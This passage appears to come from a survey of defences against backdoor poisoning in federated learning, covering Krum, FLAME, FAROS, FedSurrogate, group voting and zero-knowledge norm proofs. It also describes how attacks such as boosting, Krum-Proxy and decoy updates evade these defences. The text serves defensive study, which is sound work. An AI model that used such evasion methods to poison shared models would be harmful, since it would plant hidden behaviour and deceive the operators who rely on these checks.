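Wang and colleagues showed that Krum can exclude honest clients because their data are unusual. They gave ten honest clients some correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and gave the attacker other such pictures labelled "truck". Krum never selected an update from the attacker or any of these ten clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the ten took part in the same round, because their updates were then similar to one another.

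In a second experiment, about 90 clients with otherwise evenly distributed data took part in every round. One honest client had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker's backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the global model recognised WOW planes poorly. With plain averaging, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor.

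Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, and Krum did worse than averaging. Some of the difference would probably arise for any client with unique data, because Krum uses only one update per round. Over the 50 rounds of the attack, random selection would pick each of the 90 clients less than once on average. But the first experiment suggests that Krum selects clients with rare data less often than others.

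### Reducing the cost when data differ

How much accuracy is lost depends on the rule and the data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta compared several rules on handwritten digits with 20 machines and no attack, and found tiny differences. Multi-Krum and the geometric median did as well as averaging, training was slightly slower with the coordinate-wise median, and Krum was among the slowest. When six of the 20 machines sent large random vectors, averaging failed, but training with the geometric median continued normally. These results support the rules in the setting they were designed for, but random vectors are much easier to reject than a well-made backdoor.

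A server can make honest updates more similar by averaging clients in small groups before it applies a median. Yin and colleagues discuss a 2017 method that groups machines in this way. Suppose the server divides ten clients into five pairs at random. If the parts of honest updates specific to each client are at right angles, averaging two updates shortens those parts by about 30 per cent. Grouping also makes the median less likely to discard words that few people use. A word must occur in at least three of the five pairs to affect the median, so three clients can be enough if they are in different pairs, compared with at least five without grouping.

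With grouping, one malicious client spoils its whole group. Yin and colleagues note that the 2017 method fails if every group contains a malicious machine. A lone attacker can spoil only one group, so grouping works better against one attacker than against many. Having fewer groups may still help the attacker, because one extreme value can shift the median of a short list further.

Other methods try to recover what strict selection discards. FedSurrogate, for example, replaces only the suspicious layers of a flagged update. *Resilient Federated Chain*, from García-Márquez and colleagues, divides clients into pools. Each pool produces a candidate for the next global model, and the system adopts the one that performs best in a shared evaluation. A lone attacker can influence only one candidate, and a pool can also use a robust aggregation rule.

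An evaluation that catches backdoors is harder to design than one that catches attacks that ruin the model. *Resilient Federated Chain* builds on a scheme that picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on public test data, and a backdoored model can score well on such data. García-Márquez and colleagues therefore let operators change how they evaluate candidates, but operators still need a test that reveals an unknown backdoor.

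### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (August 2026) tested a backdoor in a model that classifies engine faults. The attack's success rate was 94.9 per cent under averaging, 49.8 per cent under the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4 per cent under Krum, each averaged over five runs.

The median and trimmed mean gave identical results because the federation had only four clients. Trimming one value at each end leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. Having so few clients also gives one attacker more influence. If the attacker's value is the highest of the four, the median lies halfway between the middle and highest of the three honest values. In the ten-client example, the attacker moved the median by only half a step in a range of eight steps. Krum also did well with four clients, but its guarantee doesn't cover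 that result because it requires at least five clients when one is malicious.

The same paper supports the claim that the length of an update hardly affects the median and trimmed mean. In an untargeted attack, the malicious client reversed its update and multiplied it by 2 or by 10. The model's prediction error was 25.3 with a factor of 2 and 25.8 with a factor of 10, a negligible difference given that results varied by about 9 between runs.

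*Bypassing Krum* (August 2026) compared an ordinary scaled backdoor with Krum-Proxy, an attack whose training objective includes being selected by Krum. The table shows the results.

| Server's rule | Scaled backdoor: attack success | Scaled backdoor: ordinary accuracy | Krum-Proxy: attack success | Krum-Proxy: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 99% | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Krum | 8% | 84% | 100% | 92% |
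| Multi-Krum | 5% | 94% | almost 100% | 93% |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack that relied on the length of the update but not the one that targeted their selection rule. Constrain-and-scale, a 2018 attack that penalises unusual updates during training, had only partial and unstable success, particularly against Krum. This fits the geometry described above, where an update can resemble those of honest clients and still not be selected.

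Multi-Krum avoided most of Krum's loss of accuracy. Under Krum, the global model was 8 percentage points more accurate when the attack succeeded than when Krum blocked it, so an operator who monitored ordinary accuracy might have thought the backdoored model was better.

Attacks that were not designed for Krum have done worse against it. On Tiny-ImageNet, Krum stopped a single-client attack by Qin and colleagues that had got past norm clipping. García-Márquez and colleagues repeated boosted backdoor attacks throughout training, and these still succeeded on most marked images under aggregation rules meant to resist them.

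*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also found that results depended on how often the attacker returned. Its experiments started from a converged model and assumed that 10 per cent of clients were malicious. The median and trimmed mean did better against boosted attacks confined to one round, but failed against attacks repeated over 300 rounds.

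On the CIFAR-10 task, with ten of 100 clients selected per round, the repeated attack would include one malicious client per round on average. A lone attacker would take part in only one round in ten on average, so the failure may not carry over to that case. One would expect this pattern from rules that allow a small shift each round. They remove most of the effect of one enormous update, but an attacker who returns often enough can accumulate many small shifts before honest training undoes them.

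## Combined defences and servers that cannot see individual updates

Norm clipping limits an update's length but not its direction, and a direction filter does the reverse. Many newer defences therefore apply several methods in sequence.

Suppose eight honest clients each send about (0.4, 0), and two attackers want to raise the second parameter. One attacker sends (−0.1, 0.3). This is shorter than an honest update, so clipping does not change it, but a direction filter removes it. The other attacker sends (4, 1), which is 14 degrees away from the honest updates and may pass the filter. Clipping to a length of 0.4 turns it into (0.388, 0.097). If the server then averages the nine remaining updates, this attacker raises the second parameter by 0.011, compared with 0.11 without clipping.

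An attacker who returns in later rounds can still build on that small change, so some defences also add noise.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined a direction filter, clipping and noise in a defence that later papers often use for comparison.

The server first computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server keeps the updates in that cluster and discards the others.

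Some earlier defences sorted updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. This discards honest updates even when nobody is attacking. It can also fail when attackers send several kinds of malicious update, because the most unusual ones may form the smaller cluster while the rest are grouped with the honest updates.

Boosting does not affect this filter if the server compares the clients' updates, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the server compares the clients' whole models, and boosting does change the direction of a whole model.

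The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates it received, including the discarded ones. If more than half of the clients are honest, this median cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update. The limit also adjusts as honest updates get shorter, which happened during training on all three data sets the paper plots. After clipping, the server gives every update the same weight. Weighting by the amount of data would let a malicious client increase its influence by claiming to have more.

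Finally, the server adds random noise to every parameter. If M is the clipping limit for the round, the noise has standard deviation

σ = λ × M, where λ = (1/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Here ε and δ set the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues state as a theorem that a model with this noise is free of backdoors, but they prove it only for linear models and acknowledge that the problem is open for neural networks. A strong guarantee would also require a lot of noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8, so the noise in each parameter would be almost five times the length of a whole clipped update. In a network with millions of parameters, that would swamp what the clients had learned. A usable amount of noise gives a much weaker guarantee, so the case for FLAME depends on its experiments.

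One of these tested how much noise the server needs with and without the other two steps. The model detected attacks on household devices from their network traffic, and 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Each table cell gives the backdoor's success rate, then ordinary accuracy.

| Noise (σ) | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 100% |
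| 0.08 | 4%, 67% | 0%, 67% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54% | 0%, 66% | 0%, 88% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. With all three steps, the lowest noise level removed the backdoor without measurably harming the model.

FLAME also reduced the success of the 2018 constrain-and-scale attack from 82 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 100 per cent to zero on Reddit. The paper says that ordinary accuracy fell by less than 0.4 percentage points in all experiments, but its table shows accuracy falling from 84.3 to 79.3 per cent in one test against backdoors on rare inputs and from 68.8 to 65.1 per cent in another.

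In another test, attackers tried to blend in by training on different amounts of poisoned data, so that their updates filled the gap between clearly malicious and honest ones. With 80 malicious clients among 200, two thirds of the models the filter admitted were malicious, and with filtering alone the backdoor succeeded every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced its success rate to zero. Malicious updates that resemble honest ones carry a weaker backdoor, which noise removes more easily.

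The filter can also discard many honest updates. On the Reddit dataset, FLAME admitted only honest models, but 78 per cent of the models it rejected were also honest. In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, it flagged about five of the 16 honest clients and left 11 of the 20 clients in the average. Eleven is the smallest cluster that FLAME accepts with 20 clients, so it probably kept little more than the majority it needed.

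Discarding honest updates can help an attacker whose update the server keeps. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker's update has a weight of 0.1, but if the server discards four honest updates, that weight rises to 0.17. Nguyen and colleagues observed a similar effect in other defences, some of which made the attack more successful than it was with no defence.

### Adjusting the filter to the round

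*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make malicious updates easier to distinguish before filtering them. The server normalises the updates and raises the size of each entry to a power φ, keeping its sign. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three times. This widens the angle between two updates whose largest entries are in different places.

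An earlier defence, Scope, uses the same power in every round. FAROS calculates it from how widely the directions vary:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) × e^(−kD)

D is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, and φ_max and k are settings chosen in advance. When the updates point in similar directions, D is close to zero and φ is close to its maximum, so small differences count for more. When the directions vary widely, φ falls towards 1, which leaves the normalised updates unchanged and avoids exaggerating differences between honest clients. Malicious updates also count towards D, so a group of attackers could perhaps send one very unusual update as a decoy to make the filter less sensitive to their other updates.

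The server then finds a small core of updates with the lowest total distance to the others, averages them, and keeps the updates closest to this average. Scope starts from a single update, which may not be typical when clients' data differ.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS against model replacement, with 20 of 200 clients selected per round and uneven data.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: ordinary accuracy | EMNIST digits: attack success | EMNIST digits: ordinary accuracy |
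|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 83.2% | 35.9% | 98.3% |
| Clipping and weak noise | 19.1% | 81.3% | 9.2% | 98.7% |
| Scope | 1.6% | 84.8% | 5.7% | 98.9% |
| FAROS | 0.5% | 85.1% | 1.8% | 98.5% |

FAROS clearly did better than clipping with weak noise, but its advantage over Scope is less certain. In a second CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper, the attack succeeded 0.71 per cent of the time against Scope and 0.65 per cent against FAROS, so results for the same defence varied between comparisons by about as much as the two defences differed. Several numbers in the text also contradict the tables, and the paper doesn't state how many clients were malicious.

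A more basic weakness is that FAROS averages the original updates after filtering, without limiting their length. It stops a boosted update only if the update's direction differs enough from the honest ones to be filtered out. An attacker who finds a backdoor in a direction close to the honest updates could boost it freely. The nearest test of this is the constrain-and-scale attack, which succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time against FAROS on CIFAR-10. But the attack was already weak, succeeding only 13.9 per cent of the time under plain averaging.

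### Looking for the backdoor layer by layer

A backdoor may change only a few layers of a network, so comparing whole updates can miss it. Suppose two updates are identical except in one layer, where they point in opposite directions. If that layer accounts for 1 per cent of each update's squared length, the cosine similarity is −1 in that layer but 0.98 overall.

FedSurrogate, the defence by Abacha and colleagues, therefore compares clients one layer at a time. In each round, the server computes the average cosine distance between clients for every layer and picks the five layers where they differ most. It clusters the clients on those layers alone, using HDBSCAN as FLAME does. A second check, based on several rounds, removes suspicious clients from the trusted cluster and readmits some of the others. The paper says a high score in this check is a sign of honesty, but its rules treat high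 scores as suspicious, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

For each client it still classifies as malicious, the server replaces the five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the client's other layers and gives the result a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a trusted client and 0.7 for a readmitted one.

FedSurrogate did well in the comparison with FLAME described earlier, but the paper reports no boost factor for the attackers. Boosting could be a problem because FedSurrogate, like FAROS, does not limit the length of updates. Suppose one attacker among 20 clients multiplies its update by 20, and the server correctly identifies it and trusts everyone else. The attacker then has a weight of 0.3 and the other 19 clients have a weight of 1 each, so its share of the average is 0.3/19.3, or about 1.6 per cent. Because the update is 20 times longer, it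 still moves the layers that the server did not replace 31 per cent of the way to the attacker's model, and a larger boost would move them further. That may not be enough for a working backdoor if most of the backdoor was in the replaced layers, but it could easily damage the model. Clipping the update first would remove this risk.

Abacha and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence works. One attack made the malicious update point in nearly the same direction as an honest one in every layer, and another placed the backdoor only in the layers where malicious and honest updates were already most alike. Neither succeeded more than 2.6 per cent of the time. An older attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor also failed, but it raised the share of honest clients flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16 per cent.

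The defence held until 35 per cent of clients were malicious. At 40 per cent the backdoor succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and at 45 per cent it succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

### Separate groups that vote

Voting limits what each client can affect, so unlike filtering, it does not depend on recognising the malicious update. The server divides the clients into groups, and each group trains its own model by federated averaging. When someone uses the system, every model gives an answer and the system returns the most common one.

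An attacker can replace its own group's model, but its update never enters the other groups' averages, so it controls only one vote however much it boosts. Suppose that 13 of 20 groups classify an image correctly, five give the same wrong answer and two give other wrong answers. In the worst case, each malicious client is in a different group that would have voted correctly, and changes that group's vote to the most common wrong answer.

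| Malicious clients | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Each malicious client can reduce the lead by two votes. The right answer is therefore safe from m malicious clients if its lead is at least 2m, or 2m + 1 if a tie would go to the wrong answer. The share of test inputs that meet this condition is the certified accuracy for m malicious clients, and no attack within the assumptions can push test accuracy below it.

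A single global model has only one vote, so its lead cannot reach 2 and its certified accuracy is essentially zero with even one malicious client. This follows from the definition, which assumes that one client can control the model completely, and model replacement comes close to that in practice. In the *CARVY-FL* experiments, one to three malicious clients were enough to make a backdoor succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time on a single model.

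FLCert, a 2022 system, assigns clients to groups at random by hashing their identifiers. This works less well when clients hold very different data. If a group's members have only pictures of 0s and 1s, their model cannot recognise a 2, so its vote on pictures of 2s is useless. CARVY-FL therefore tries to give each group clients with different data. Each client first trains for one pass over its data, and the server clusters the resulting updates to estimate which clients have similar data. The server then forms each group by taking one client from each cluster.

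The tests used 100 clients, each with images from only two classes of handwritten digits or clothing. With 50 digit images per client and no malicious clients, both systems had a certified accuracy of about 90 per cent. CARVY-FL stayed above 80 per cent with up to five malicious clients, and FLCert did so with up to two. With nine malicious clients, CARVY-FL was still above 60 per cent, which means that at least 19 of the 20 models agreed on the right answer for most digits.

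The researchers also ran an actual attack that combined a visible trigger with model replacement inside each group. With eight malicious clients, the attack's success rate on digits was about 50 per cent lower under CARVY-FL than under FLCert. With ten or eleven, it was sometimes higher under CARVY-FL, because the test placed every malicious client in a different CARVY-FL group, while FLCert's random assignment put some of them together.

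The way CARVY-FL forms groups weakens its guarantee. The proof requires every group except the attacker's to train as it would have without the attacker. FLCert meets this requirement because it assigns clients to groups with a hash function, so an attacker cannot change anyone else's group. In CARVY-FL, the groups depend on updates that clients send. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could influence which cluster it joins. A malicious update might also change how honest clients are grouped. Even without an attack, the clustering produced 25 groups instead of 20 in two of the trials with clothing images.

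The guarantee also covers a share of inputs rather than any particular input. An attacker who can choose the target will look for an input on which the models already disagree, because one extra vote may then be enough to change the prediction. Such inputs may well include the rare ones that make good backdoors.

Voting also requires running 20 models for every prediction, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the clients. Adding groups does not always help. With 100 groups, each client trained alone on two classes, and certified accuracy fell to almost zero.

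### Comparing defences under the same conditions

Most papers choose their own attacks, data and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. *SoK*, the 2025 benchmark that retested both 2018 attacks, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, including FLAME, norm clipping, the median and Krum. It tested 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, data and training algorithm. All clients took part in every round.

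Among attacks that try to ruin the model, the most damaging differed by data set. On MNIST digits, they included attacks that hide small changes within the normal spread of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, they included simple random noise and reversed updates. A defence that does well against one attack on one data set may therefore do much worse against another attack or on another data set.

How well a defence works also depends on how the data are divided among participants. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AlignIns, a defence that checks whether updates agree in direction and sign, let backdoors succeed 61 per cent of the time when the data were divided unevenly. When the data were divided evenly, the rate was 0.3 per cent, slightly lower than FedSurrogate's 0.4 per cent. FLAME stopped the backdoors in both cases, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on even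 data and 6.8 on uneven data. These differences are larger than many of the improvements papers report for new defences.

*SoK* describes FLAME and similar systems as improvements on earlier filters, but warns that too much complexity and too many settings can make a defence less reliable in new situations. FLAME also compares every pair of updates, as Krum does, so the computation it needs grows just as steeply with the number of clients.

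Attacks tailored to clipping and filtering have broken several combined defences, so success against older attacks is weak evidence of security.

### Defences that work on hidden updates

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates. It can add noise to that sum, but it cannot sort the clients' values to find a median, compute the distances that Krum needs, or cluster the updates by direction. FLAME, FAROS and FedSurrogate all need individual updates.

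Nguyen and colleagues propose a version of FLAME with two servers that are assumed not to cooperate. Each client splits its update into two parts, one for each server, that look random separately but add up to the update. If arithmetic wraps around at 100, for example, a client can split the number 7 into 63 and 44. The servers then use a cryptographic protocol to compute the distances between updates and to cluster, clip and average them without revealing the updates to either server. This requires much more computation than adding numbers, so this version replaces HDBSCAN with a simpler clustering algorithm. If the two servers did cooperate, they could reconstruct every update.

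Voting with random groups is easier to combine with secure aggregation because the server can assign clients by their identifiers and needs only the sum of each group's updates to train that group's model. But a sum over five clients hides each client's update less well than a sum over 100. CARVY-FL loses part of this advantage because the server has to see every client's first update to form the groups.

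### Proving that a hidden update is short

Norm clipping treats each update separately, so the server can enforce a limit without comparing clients' updates. A malicious client may not clip its own update, so the server can require a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm is within the limit. The proof lets the server verify this without seeing the update or learning anything else about it.

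The client starts by rounding its update to whole numbers and committing to each of them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It hides the number, but the client cannot change the number afterwards. A common form is

C(x, r) = g^x × h^r

where x is the number, r is a random value that hides it, and g and h are public values. The arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from C to x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers:

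C(x_1, r_1) × C(x_2, r_2) = C(x_1 + x_2, r_1 + r_2)

The client then proves that the squares of the committed numbers add up to at most M², the square of the length limit. In the ten-client example, the limit of 0.1 is 10 when counted in hundredths, so the squares may add up to at most 100. An honest client with the update (0.04, 0.03) commits to 4 and 3, whose squares add up to 25. The difference between 100 and 25 is 75, which is 1001011 in binary. The client commits to these seven digits and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. This shows that the difference is not negative, without revealing it.

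Boosting turns the update (3, −4) into (300, −400), whose squares add up to 250,000. The difference is now negative and cannot be written in seven binary digits, so the attacker cannot produce a valid proof.

The client also has to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped around at 1,009, the square of 45, which is 2,025, would become 7. An attacker could then pass off an entry of 45 as within a limit of 10. Real systems wrap around at an enormous number, but an attacker could still look for entries that have the same effect.

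Finally, the server must check that the update in the proof is the one that enters the sum. It multiplies all the clients' commitments and checks that the result matches the sum from secure aggregation. This check fails if an attacker proves that one update is short and then adds a longer one. The check alone does not identify the attacker, who could disrupt every round until the server found another way to exclude them.

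RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, published between 2021 and 2023, combine secure aggregation with checks on hidden updates. In RoFL, clients commit to their updates and attach proofs that the updates pass the checks. In EIFFeL, clients jointly check shares of one another's updates. ACORN uses more compact proofs, so clients send less data.

The client has to send more data and do more calculations as the model gets larger. The image classifier from the 2018 attack has 2.7 million parameters, so an update takes about 11 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. If the client committed to each parameter separately, using a common commitment size of 32 bytes, the commitments would take 86 megabytes. A single commitment can cover many parameters, which saves most of this data, but the client still has to do calculations for every parameter.

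The server also can't set the clipping limit to the median length of the updates, as FLAME does, because secure aggregation hides those lengths. It can instead use a fixed limit, or ask clients for some information about the lengths of their updates and accept a small loss of privacy.

A client can also prove other properties of its own update, such as its cosine similarity to the global model's last change, but a proof cannot easily replace a comparison with other clients' hidden updates. A proof of length alone gives the server only the protection of ordinary norm clipping.
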